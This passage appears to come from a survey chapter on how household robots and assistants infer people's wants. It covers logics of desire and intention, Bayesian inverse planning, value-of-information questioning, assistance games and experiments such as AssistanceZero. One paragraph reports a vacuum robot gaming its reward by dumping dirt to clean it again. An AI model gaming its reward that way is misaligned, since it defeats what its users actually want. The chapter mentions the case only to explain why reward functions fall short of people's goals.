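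### Wants as relations to sentences

A robot can avoid closure by recording a want as a relation between a person and a sentence. Haas (1983) developed this idea for beliefs in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*. His robot stores what it believes as sentences, such as `(white snow)`. To record that John believes the same thing, it names the sentence by putting a quotation mark in front of it and writes `(believe John '(white snow))`. Haas assumed for simplicity that everyone stores the same belief in the same form.

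He thought possible worlds were flawed because they leave out the work of inference. For example, students may believe the axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics. It follows that every set can be well-ordered (arranged so that each part of it has a first member), but a teacher would be foolish to assume that the students have worked this out. Possible worlds also imply that someone who knows that Mary's telephone number is six times thirty-one squared knows what her number is, even though that person would have to work out that it is 5766 before dialing it.

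The robot could record Ana's want as `(want Ana '(has Ana coffee))`. It no longer follows that Ana wants coffee or tea, because that is a different sentence, which the robot has not recorded as one of her wants. But "coffee and a biscuit" and "a biscuit and coffee" are also different sentences, and the robot needs a rule to get from one to the other. Haas supplied rules for how people retrieve beliefs from memory and reason with them, but somebody would have to write the corresponding rules for wants.

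Haas also wanted to allow beliefs that refer to themselves. For example, someone might come to believe that she never forgets anything that interests her strongly. If this belief interests her strongly, it applies to itself. Haas therefore used a single language that can describe its own sentences, and warned that this introduces paradoxes that are not easy to avoid.

The logician Richard Montague published an important paradox of this kind in 1963. In a language that can name its own sentences and express some arithmetic, one can construct a sentence D that is provably equivalent to `Know('¬D')`, or "it is known that D is false". Now add two rules that look harmless. Whatever is known is true, and whatever we can prove is known. A contradiction follows:

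1. Suppose D is true. Then it is known that D is false, so D is false. This is impossible, so we have proved that D is false.
2. Since we have proved that D is false, it is known that D is false.
3. But that is equivalent to D, so D is true after all.

The argument doesn't apply directly to wanting, because step 1 depends on the rule that whatever is known is true. No such rule holds for wanting, since Ana can want coffee without getting it.

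However, the logician Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a similar argument works for belief, which can also be false. A person ends up believing everything if she believes everything that follows from her beliefs, believes that whatever she believes is true, and believes that she has each of her beliefs. To get the same result for wanting, Ana would have to want everything that follows from her wants, want each of her wants to come true, and want to have each of her wants. The last condition is false of anyone trying to give up cigarettes, and the first is the closure rule that the sentence approach avoids.

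So the paradox does not arise for wanting unless a designer adds such rules. It is still a problem for the robot, which must also reason about what Ana knows, because Montague's rules are much more plausible for knowledge. Modal operators avoid the paradox because they do not name sentences, so nobody can construct D with them. Rao and Georgeff can therefore safely include a rule that anyone who intends something has the goal of intending it. Another solution is a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe only those below it. Haas rejected this because it rules out beliefs that refer to themselves.

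### Wants as preferences

Nicholas wants a free trip on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. A free trip on Concorde is a trip on Concorde, so if wants are closed under logical consequence, he also wants a trip on Concorde. But he would rather stay at home than pay for one.

The linguist Irene Heim discussed this example in 1992. On her definition, roughly, a person wants p if, for every world that fits her beliefs, she prefers the most similar worlds where p is true to the most similar worlds where p is false. Nicholas likes a free trip best, then staying at home, then a trip he pays for. He believes that Concorde tickets cost thousands of pounds and that nobody is offering him one. The most similar worlds where he takes a trip are therefore ones where he pays, and he likes these less than staying at home. So by this definition he doesn't want a trip, but he does want a *free* trip, because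 he prefers that to staying at home.

Wanting "coffee and a biscuit" has the same logical form as wanting something that is "free and a trip". If Ana wants coffee and a biscuit, a robot can usually conclude that she wants a biscuit, but she might want one only to dip in her coffee. The robot should treat this inference as a good guess.

Heim's definition gives a less certain answer about Ana's late coffee. Suppose Ana has decided to have the coffee and expects to lie awake, and that she prefers coffee and a sleepless night to no coffee and a good night's sleep. To decide whether she wants to be awake, the robot has to compare the outcome she expects with the most similar worlds in which she sleeps. If she has coffee in those worlds but it doesn't keep her awake, she prefers them, so she doesn't want to be awake. If she has no coffee in those worlds, she likes them less, and the definition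 wrongly implies that she wants to be awake. The robot therefore needs the right standard of similarity to get the right answer.

Jon Doyle, Yoav Shoham and Michael Wellman proposed a related logic in 1991 that compares outcomes with other things equal. Ana prefers having coffee to not having it, whether or not she sleeps, and prefers sleeping to lying awake, whether or not she has coffee. The robot can conclude that she wants coffee and wants to sleep, which seems right. But at eleven at night she can have only one of them, so other things are not equal, and these two preferences do not determine which she would choose.

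Preferences also let the robot choose what to do when the best outcome is unavailable. If it knows only that Ana has coffee in all her favoured worlds, it can't work out what she would like when the coffee runs out. Craig Boutilier's 1994 logic handles this with conditional preferences, where "ideally B, given A" is true if B holds in the best worlds where A holds. Ideally Ana has coffee, but given that there is no coffee, ideally she has tea. However, whatever follows from B also holds in those best worlds, so the closure problem returns. For instance, if ideally Nicholas has a free trip on Concorde, then ideally he has a trip on Concorde.

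All three approaches order outcomes without saying how much better one is than another. Reward functions add this information as numbers.

### Wants that conflict

Wants often conflict, and a logic based on favoured worlds gives absurd results when they do. Suppose Ana wants coffee and wants to sleep, but cannot have both in any world she thinks possible. No world satisfies all her wants, so G is empty. Every statement is true in all the worlds of an empty set, since there is no world where it fails. The logic therefore implies that Ana wants everything, including things she would hate. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by requiring goals to be consistent. They treat goals as desires that the agent has already chosen between, but a robot may meet Ana before she has chosen.

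Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, represent motives as *default rules*, which hold unless something overrides them. The premise of a rule makes its conclusion desirable. Hunger, for example, makes it desirable to eat soon, but a wish to lose weight may override this. The rules have priorities, and when two conflicting rules have equal priority, the theory produces several *extensions*, each a reasonable set of conclusions. If someone lying in bed is moved equally by ambition and laziness, he gets up in one extension and stays in bed in the other.

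The logic also produces two extensions for Ana's late coffee, one with coffee and one with sleep, and does not collapse. Wassel and Thomason suggest that a person might choose between extensions arbitrarily, but a robot can do better by asking Ana.

Default rules can express wants that depend on circumstances. Wassel and Thomason give the example of someone who wants to go to Chicago by bus or train if there are no flights. They also consider a robot that recharges itself. If it does so only when its battery falls below 50 per cent, it will ignore a charging station when it has 90 per cent left, even if it is next to the station and has nothing else to do. A default rule could instead make recharging desirable whenever the battery is not full, and raise its priority as the battery runs down.

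They also explain how one want leads to another. A traveller unpacks at a hotel and finds he has forgotten his toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime, and brushing requires toothpaste, so by a further rule he also desires toothpaste, with the same priority. If he doesn't know where to buy any, he can't complete his plan, and he comes to want to know where there is a drugstore. When he passes one on the way to an appointment, he recognises his chance. If he gave up brushing his teeth that night, the desire for toothpaste would disappear too. An assistant could use the same reasoning to notice that Ana has coffee every morning, that coffee requires beans, and that there are none left.

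Wassel and Thomason point out a case their theory cannot handle. A dieter is equally tempted by cheesecake and by keeping to the diet, and sensibly settles for a low-calorie dessert. Each extension satisfies one motive and overrides the other, and neither contains the low-calorie dessert, because the dieter had no desire for it. Similarly, the robot would never consider offering Ana hot chocolate at eleven, though she might be glad of it.

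In standard default logics, an extension contains all the logical consequences of its contents. If the robot's facts include that coffee keeps Ana awake, the extension with coffee also contains her being awake. The robot must therefore take her wants only from the conclusions of the motive rules, or the side-effect problem will return.

### Why intention is a separate notion

Ana wants to see a film tonight and also wants to finish a report. She can want both even if she has time for only one, but she can't sensibly intend both. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that intentions are more than combinations of beliefs and desires. He regarded them as partial plans that a person commits to and fills in later.

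If the robot learns that Ana *intends* to see the film, it can conclude more than it could from the want alone. She will look for ways to get to the cinema, turn down conflicting plans, and try another way of getting there if she misses her bus. In "Intention Is Choice with Commitment", Cohen and Levesque aimed to account for these three roles of intention.

The roles of intention also help distinguish side effects from intended effects. At eleven at night, Ana looks for coffee but not for other ways to stay awake. She might put in earplugs to help her sleep, and if she dozes off, she won't try to wake herself up. A robot that watched for such signs would have evidence that she did not intend to stay awake. Rao and Georgeff's logic leaves open whether she intended to.

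A helpful robot also needs to predict when Ana will give up. Rao and Georgeff describe several kinds of commitment. If Ana is *blindly committed* to having coffee, she keeps the intention until she believes she has coffee, even after the robot tells her there is none in the flat and the shops are closed. If she is *single-minded*, she also drops the intention when she believes she can no longer get coffee. If she is *open-minded*, she drops it when having coffee is no longer her goal, for example because she now wants to go to bed.

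Rao and Georgeff prove from their axioms that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that she has succeeded. This follows because one axiom is that nobody keeps an intention for ever, and a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by believing that she has achieved it. Rao and Georgeff admit that the result is less useful than they would like, since it holds whether or not the agent acts on her intentions. They then prove a version in which she does only what she intends and does not lose relevant beliefs.

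Such axioms describe when an agent drops an intention, but not when she *ought* to reconsider it. Cariani argues that the principles for reconsidering intentions that researchers have worked out in enough detail are either too specific to one task or too hard to compute.

### Testing intentions in a robot

Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether a robot works better when it reasons about its own intentions. Their robot stores an *activity*, which consists of a name, a goal and a plan for reaching it. The robot tracks which step it has reached, carries out intended actions without delay and keeps unfulfilled intentions. It looks for observations relevant to the goal as well as to the current step.

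In a simulated office with four rooms, the robot had to move objects such as books to particular places. Gomez and colleagues compared it with a planner that checked only the outcome of its current action. They ran about 800 paired trials in each of five scenarios, giving both planners the same starting positions and unexpected events. Overall, the robot with intentions achieved its goal 100 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the planner without them.

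The advantage of planning with intentions depended on the scenario. When nothing unexpected happened, both planners always succeeded, and the one without intentions took 0.45 times as much planning time on average. When someone else had already moved the second book to the library, both succeeded again, but the planner without intentions took about three times as long because it kept searching for the book elsewhere. In the hardest scenario, the first book, already delivered, disappeared from the library while the robot was putting down the second. The planner with intentions always recovered, but the other never did because it did not detect that anything was wrong.

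Gomez and colleagues also ran about 50 trials with each of two physical robots. One moved objects on a table, and the other, a wheeled robot without an arm, asked a person to pick things up for it. The researchers report that both robots achieved their goals and that the results were similar to those in the simulation.

The comparison is a little unfair to the planner without intentions. If it had checked before stopping that both books were in the library, it could have noticed the missing book without any theory of intentions. Gomez and colleagues rejected reasoning about *every* observation because it would take too much computation in complex settings, but checking the goal at the end takes much less. The study supports keeping a plan connected to its purpose, but it provides weaker evidence that intention has to be a separate item in the robot's memory.

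These were also the robot's own intentions. The experiments did not test whether it could work out its owner's intentions, though Gomez and colleagues mention earlier work that used a related theory to recognise an observed agent's actions and intentions. If Ana intends to go to the cupboard and notices the coffee on the shelf on her way, a robot with such a theory could predict that she will stop there.

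### What the reasoning costs

The robot has to finish its reasoning before Ana reaches the cupboard. McCarthy and Haas both used first-order logic, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows in that logic, so designers restrict the language or limit how long the search runs. Rao and Georgeff (1995) reported that critics of logics of belief, desire and intention said they lacked complete sets of axioms and efficient methods of computation. Some decision theorists also doubted that an agent needed all three attitudes.

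Reasoning with possible worlds takes a lot of computation because their number doubles with each yes-or-no fact the robot is unsure about. Ten such facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, and thirty give more than a billion. Gouidis, Vassiliades and colleagues avoid this in *Towards a Formal Framework for Social Robots with Theory of Mind* by giving the robot rules for what people believe instead of sets of worlds. Under these rules, an observer who notices an event and believes that all the conditions for its effect are met will believe that the effect occurs.

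When a condition is unknown, the robot records a link between the condition and the effect. Suppose it sees Ana switch on the kettle but doesn't know whether the kettle is plugged in. If it later finds the plug in the socket, it can conclude that the water was heating. These links take a lot of computation. Gouidis and colleagues can leave them out, and the robot will then miss some conclusions, but those it does draw are still sound. Their program runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, and keeps a record of what the robot thinks a person believes.

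Planning is harder still when the robot has to consider what Ana believes about the flatmate's beliefs, what the flatmate believes about Ana's, and so on. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Andersen showed in 2011 that in a standard logic for such planning, the problem is *undecidable* when there are several agents, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists. Guillaume Aucher and Bolander showed in 2013 that this remains true even if the actions change only what people know or believe, not the physical world. This is because the agents' beliefs about one another can grow more complicated without limit during a plan, and a plan can use them to imitate any computer program.

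Household robots are still possible. If a robot has a finite number of actions and considers only plans of up to ten steps, it can in principle check every plan. It may miss a longer plan that would have worked, but Ana is unlikely to wait that long for a cup of coffee.

In the table, a bad inference is either a false conclusion or a useful one that the robot fails to draw.

| How the robot represents wants | Good inference | Bad inference |
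|---|---|---|
| True in all favoured worlds | Ana wants coffee and a biscuit, so she wants a biscuit. | Ana wants coffee, so she wants coffee or tea. |
| Separate belief, goal and intention worlds | Ana intends to see a film, so she believes that she can. | Ana intends to have coffee, so she intends to have coffee or tea. |
| Relation to a stored sentence | Ana wants whatever the robot has recorded, and more only if a rule allows it. | Without an extra rule, the robot can't get from "coffee and a biscuit" to "a biscuit and coffee". |
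| Preference between outcomes | Ana likes tea better than nothing, so she wants tea when the coffee runs out. | With the wrong standard of similarity, Ana wants coffee late at night, so she wants to be awake. |
| Default rules with priorities | Ana wants coffee every morning, so she wants beans in the house. | The robot never concludes that she might settle for hot chocolate. |

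## The view that wants must be estimated with probabilities

Default rules can leave a robot with two sets of conclusions, one in which Ana has her late coffee and one in which she sleeps, without indicating which she is more likely to choose. Researchers who favour probabilities have the robot assign one to each want its owner might have. The robot raises or lowers these probabilities as evidence comes in, and does whatever is best on balance.

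Supporters of this view argue mainly that an owner never tells a robot everything she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the reward function only approximated that goal.

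Everyday requests leave out even more. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated household assistant on requests such as "prepare an omelet for breakfast". The user also had unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving the drinks first. Ana could give longer instructions, but she would have to foresee everything that might matter.

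A robot that treats an instruction as complete also can't find out that it was wrong. Suppose it gives "Ana wants coffee" a probability of 1. Under the rules of probability, no later evidence can lower it, so the robot would keep offering her coffee even as she pushed the cup away.

This is a good argument for considering several possible wants, but it doesn't show that the robot must assign them probabilities. The robot could keep a plain list and ask Ana about them. Probabilities become useful when it has to choose between acting on its best guess and interrupting her.

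### Planning in reverse

A planner works out what a person would sensibly do, given what she wants and believes. *Inverse planning* infers her wants and beliefs from her actions by finding those that would have made her actions sensible.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied it to a student looking for lunch on a university campus. Three food trucks visit the campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two places to park, and a building may hide one of them from the student. An observer watches her walk and calculates as follows:

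1. List the candidate states of mind. Each one combines a reward for eating at each truck with a probability for each thing that might be in the hidden space: the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.
2. For each candidate, use a planner to find how likely a student in that state of mind would be to make each move.
3. Combine these probabilities along the path she actually took. This gives the likelihood of the walk for that candidate.
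4. Multiply the likelihood by the candidate's prior probability.
5. Divide each result by the total of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols:

`P(want, belief | walk) ∝ P(walk | want, belief) × P(want, belief)`

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule, which gives *Bayesian theory of mind* its name.

The planner in the second step has to allow for what the student can't see. Each move costs her 1, and eating brings the reward that the candidate gives to that truck, from −20 to 100. She revises her belief about the hidden space once she can see it. The planner therefore weighs a certain lunch nearby against a longer walk that might reveal a better one. (The technical name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.)

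People don't always take the best action, so the planner gives every action some chance:

`P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)`

The number β sets how reliably the person does what is best for her. Suppose it would be worth 2.2 more to Ana to go where she believes her drink is than to go to the other place. With β = 1, the probability that she goes to the first place is 0.9. With β = 2 it is almost 0.99, and with β = 0 she chooses at random.

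In one of the animations, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. She evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese. But she probably likes Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appears, because otherwise she had little reason to look behind the building. The observer has to infer her want and her belief together to reach this conclusion. She would have stopped at the Korean truck if she had loved Mexican food but been sure that the Mexican truck was absent, or if she had expected to find that truck but not cared for Mexican food.

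### Comparing the model with human judgements

Baker and colleagues showed such animations to 17 volunteers at MIT and excluded one who had not understood the instructions. The animations varied the student's starting point and path, the shape of the building, and whether one or two trucks were present. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what she had believed about the hidden space before she set off. Many of them were confused when an animation stopped halfway, so the researchers analysed only the 54 of 78 trials that ran to the end.

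They compared the full model with two simpler ones. In the first, the student always knows where every truck is. In the second, her beliefs never change, whatever she sees. The table gives the correlation between each model's estimates and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Wants | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
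| The student's beliefs never change | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The model in which the student knows everything resembles a robot that has only its own record of where things are. The model often gets the want right, because people tend to walk towards what they want, but it fails when the student acts on a mistake or a hope. Baker and colleagues suggest that wants are easier to read than beliefs for a similar reason. Reaching for a glass shows what someone wants more directly than any movement shows what she thinks is in it.

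The study was small, and the researchers adjusted the models' settings to fit the same ratings. More importantly, the student was a cartoon, so it had no real wants to get right. The results suggest that inverse planning resembles the way people interpret one another, but not that it can find out what a living person wants. Most of the largest mismatches came from animations in which the student took a longer route that no want or belief could justify, and real owners take such routes too.

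The model also does not represent intentions separately. It can predict the student's detour to look behind the building, but it does not represent what we would naturally call her goal at that moment, which is to find out what is there.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds to the planner drawbacks that depend on how people are related to one another, alongside physical effort and the value of the goal. If Ana avoids the shelf because a guest she hardly knows is standing there, a model that counts only her steps might indicate that she doesn't want what is on it.

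### Four explanations of one walk

In Ana's kitchen, the coffee is now on the shelf and the tea is in the cupboard. Before Ana moves, the robot gives a probability of 0.5 to her wanting coffee and 0.5 to her wanting tea. Whichever drink she wants, it gives a probability of 0.8 to her belief about where the drinks are being out of date. With probability 0.9 she walks to where she believes her drink is, and with probability 0.1 she walks to the other place. Ana then goes to the cupboard.

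| Ana's want | Her belief about the drinks | Prior | Chance of going to the cupboard | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Out of date | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Coffee | Up to date | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Tea | Out of date | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Tea | Up to date | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The last column adds up to 0.50, of which the two coffee rows make up 0.37. The probability that she wants coffee is therefore 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74.

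A robot that assumed Ana knew about the swap would use only the "up to date" rows. It would calculate the probability that she wanted coffee as 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.10, and so be fairly confident that she wanted tea. If there were an even chance that her belief was out of date, the probability of coffee would be 0.5, and the walk would be no evidence of what she wanted. In general, if *r* is the probability that her belief is out of date, the probability of coffee after the walk is 0.1 + 0.8*r*.

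After the walk, the probability that Ana's belief is out of date is still 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, but her belief and her want are now correlated. If she says she wants coffee, the robot can conclude with probability 0.36 / 0.37, or about 0.97, that she doesn't know about the swap, and tell her where the coffee is.

Further evidence works the same way. Suppose Ana opens the cupboard, sees the tea, leaves it there and heads for the shelf. She now knows where the drinks are, so this move has probability 0.9 if she wants coffee and 0.1 if she wants tea. The probability of coffee rises from 0.74 to 0.666 / (0.666 + 0.026), or about 0.96.

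### When a question is worth asking

The robot still has to decide how to act on the 0.74 probability that Ana wants coffee. Suppose the right drink is worth +1 to her, the wrong drink is worth −1, and having to answer a question is worth −0.2. Bringing coffee after she walks to the cupboard is then worth 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 on average. If the robot asks and learns for certain which drink she wants, it brings the right one every time, which is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it should ask.

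If the owner wants the likelier drink with probability *p*, bringing it has an expected value of 2*p* − 1. This reaches 0.8 when *p* is 0.9, and above that the robot should bring the drink without asking. After the second move, for example, the probability that the owner wants coffee is 0.96, so bringing it is worth about 0.92.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the right numbers to use. Sometimes this hardly matters. By the formula above, neither drink can reach 0.9 after the first walk unless *r* is exactly 0 or 1, so the robot should ask even if its designer has only a vague idea of how likely Ana is to know about the swap. But a small difference in *r* can also change the decision. If Ana is on the phone and a question subtracts 0.6 from the value of the outcome, asking is worth only 0.4. The robot should then bring coffee if *r* is 0.8, but ask if *r* is 0.7, because bringing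 coffee would be worth only 0.32.

In economics and statistics, the *value of information* is how much a piece of information improves the decision that follows. Here it is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, which is more than the penalty for asking the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, that makes this comparison. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the possible answers, revises its estimates and calculates how much better it could then act. It asks only if the gain is greater than the penalty.

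Other assistants ask questions to reduce uncertainty. Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty. It is highest when all the possible goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that asks a question when the entropy over the person's goals exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls, so the robot doesn't ask several in a row.

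This rule leaves out how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Ana would be nearly as happy with the wrong drink, whether she wants coffee or tea, so that the wrong drink is worth 0.9 instead of −1. The robot is just as uncertain as before, but bringing coffee is now worth 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.974, and asking would only waste her time.

REVOIR can also allow for corrections. If Ana can hand back the wrong drink and get the right one, and the whole mistake lowers the outcome's value to her by 0.5, then bringing coffee straight away is worth 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.87, which is more than asking is worth.

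All these sums assume that Ana's answer settles what she wants, but answers often don't settle wants more complicated than a drink. In an experiment in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people played the assistant. Each talked with a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns and then ranked 15 products. They put the wanted product first only 48 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent when it was a travel mug. Asking can still be worthwhile when answers are unreliable. With the original costs, the robot should ask Ana as long as her answer would lead it to the right drink more than 84 per cent of the time.

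### Assistance games

So far Ana has acted as if the robot were not there. Inferring wants by passively watching someone is typical of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour (usually there are many). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

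They therefore proposed what researchers now call an *assistance game*, a model in which a robot and a person share one reward function that only the person knows. A game of this kind specifies:

- the states that the world can be in, and the actions open to the person and to the robot;
- how likely each new state is, given the present state and what both of them do;
- a set of possible values for θ, which stands for what the person wants and which only she observes;
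- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and that both players receive;
- the initial probabilities of the states and of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The robot has no goal separate from the person's. It does well only if she does, so it has a reason to learn θ and she has a reason to help it. Nobody has to program the teaching or the asking separately.

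Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why a person might depart from her own best action. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

If she does what is best at that moment, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

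A robot that assumes its owner is only doing her own tasks may therefore misread an owner who is trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the related point that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in each situation for each want. If Ana always goes to the cupboard first to get a mug, her walk there is no evidence of which drink she wants.

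Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at those probabilities. This is the clearest theoretical support for holding explicit probabilities over wants, though it doesn't rule out other methods that perform equally well.

The proof assumes that θ is the only thing hidden from either player. In the game, both players see the current state of the world, so Ana would know that the coffee is on the shelf. A robot built on this assumption would interpret her walk as the second robot did above and give coffee a probability of 0.10. For the robot to serve her on the day of the swap, its designer would have to treat her beliefs as hidden too, as Baker and colleagues did with the student's.

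Even without false beliefs, these games are hard to solve. The first general method had to consider a number of actions that grows exponentially with the number of possible wants. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor and the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the simulated person taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching.

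Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied games in which a person and an assistant interact many times. The person sees something about the world that the assistant can't, and the assistant sees only her actions. Their efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the value that the best pair of policies would have achieved. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This limit concerns the hardest cases, which don't include a kitchen with two drinks.

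### Tests in kitchens and in Minecraft

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) combined a person's words with her actions to infer her goal. A language model estimated how likely she would be to say what she said if she had a given goal, and inverse planning estimated how likely she would be to act as she did. In simple simulated worlds, using both identified goals much more accurately than using either alone.

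Ghose and colleagues extended the combination to goals that nobody has listed in advance. Their robot hears a vague request such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", watches the first steps, and keeps updating a list of dishes the person may be making. They ran 967 simulated trials in which a person and a robot took turns cooking, with recipes that averaged about 23 steps.

A small language model that chose actions directly, without estimating goals, caused 13.1 unnecessary steps per meal. An earlier method that estimated goals from dialogue alone caused 13.4. The new robot caused 4.9 without asking questions and 4.1 when it could ask them, and a larger language model reduced this to 3.1. The robot asked about two questions per meal on average.

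Without questions, the robot's best guess about the dish was right 57.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than the dialogue method's 56.7 per cent. Yet it made far fewer mistakes, so most of the reduction must have come from how it chose its actions. Questions raised the accuracy of its best guess to over 75 per cent.

The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, but only with three people from their own research group. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step, and Ana would have opened the cupboard in that time.

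Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household cooking, measuring how many of the user's unstated preferences the finished meal satisfied. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent when it had examples of other users' preferences. A language model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR.

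In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, some users could correct the assistant after it answered. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections, whereas the other methods asked more. However, all the users were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to another. Even its best result in the kitchen left over 40 per cent of preferences unsatisfied.

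In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran another set of tests, with both simulated players and real people, in a version of Minecraft, a video game where players build things out of blocks. The player can see the plan of a house, but her assistant can't. They share a score, which rises by one point when either of them places or removes a block correctly and falls by one when either gets it wrong. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

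No robot could list so many candidates, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate, for each position in the grid, the probability that each type of block belongs there. Another part of the network predicts what the player will do next. The assistant then searches through possible action sequences and uses both predictions to estimate the value of each.

With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158. The researchers also tried PPO, a widely used method of learning by trial and error that makes no separate prediction of the goal. It built at most 7 per cent, even after they adjusted it to help. They think PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the player wanted and what to do about it at the same time from noisy rewards.

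They also trained an assistant to imitate first people building houses and then an expert helping them. A more lifelike simulated player needed 245 actions alone, 241 with this assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the imitator had only nine recorded games with an expert assistant to learn from.

Finally, 16 people each built a house four times, in varying orders: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them. This is good evidence that estimating a hidden goal can help real people, although the goal in Minecraft was a fixed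 plan on the screen, and every block was clearly right or wrong.

### Formal reasoning without McCarthy's logic

Inverse planning, as Baker and colleagues describe it, is fully formal reasoning. It represents each candidate want and belief separately and uses Bayes' rule to determine what the observer may conclude. If Ana says that she knows about the swap, the robot can set the probability that her belief is out of date to zero, keep everything else the same and calculate a probability of 0.10 for coffee.

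Baker (2012), in a doctoral thesis also called *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, held that observers explain an action by finding the mental states that make it look most rational in the circumstances. This is McCarthy's principle of rationality with probabilities added. Baker claimed only that observers expect people to be roughly rational, not that people always are.

McCarthy treated a want as a relation between a person and a concept, but here it is a set of numbers attached to outcomes. This avoids some of the trouble with closure, because the robot looks for the most valuable action instead of trying to satisfy every statement on a list. Coffee may logically imply "coffee or tea", but bringing tea to someone who wants coffee has a value of −1. The robot can also use the numbers to decide whether Ana's late coffee is worth a sleepless night, a question the logics often left open.

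However, numbers attached to outcomes don't show how Ana thinks of those outcomes. After the swap, having the contents of the cupboard and having tea are the same outcome, so the designer has to include each reading of "bring me what is in the cupboard" as a separate candidate. With McCarthy's notation, the designer can build both readings from the same parts. The designer can also write a general rule about everyone who is mistaken about where something is, whereas the calculation for Ana covers one person and two drinks.

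Somebody also has to supply the candidate wants. If hot chocolate is not on the list, its probability is zero and no evidence can raise it. REVOIR and the cooking robot avoid this by having a language model write new candidates in English as they run. A sentence such as "she wants whatever is in the cupboard" can also keep the description that a reward function would lose, but then no stated rule determines what follows from the sentence.

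Exact calculation takes so much computation that designers move further from stated rules. Baker and colleagues allowed seven levels of reward for each of three trucks, which gives 7³ = 343 sets of wants before counting any beliefs, and each set needs its own plan. *MindZero* (2026) describes a language model that learns to output candidate beliefs and goals with their probabilities. These are still explicit, but the model does not work through Bayes' rule to connect them to the evidence.

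After training AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues switched off its search, so that it no longer used its estimates of the goal to plan and the network chose each action directly. It still built 27 per cent of the house.

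## The view that learned models are enough

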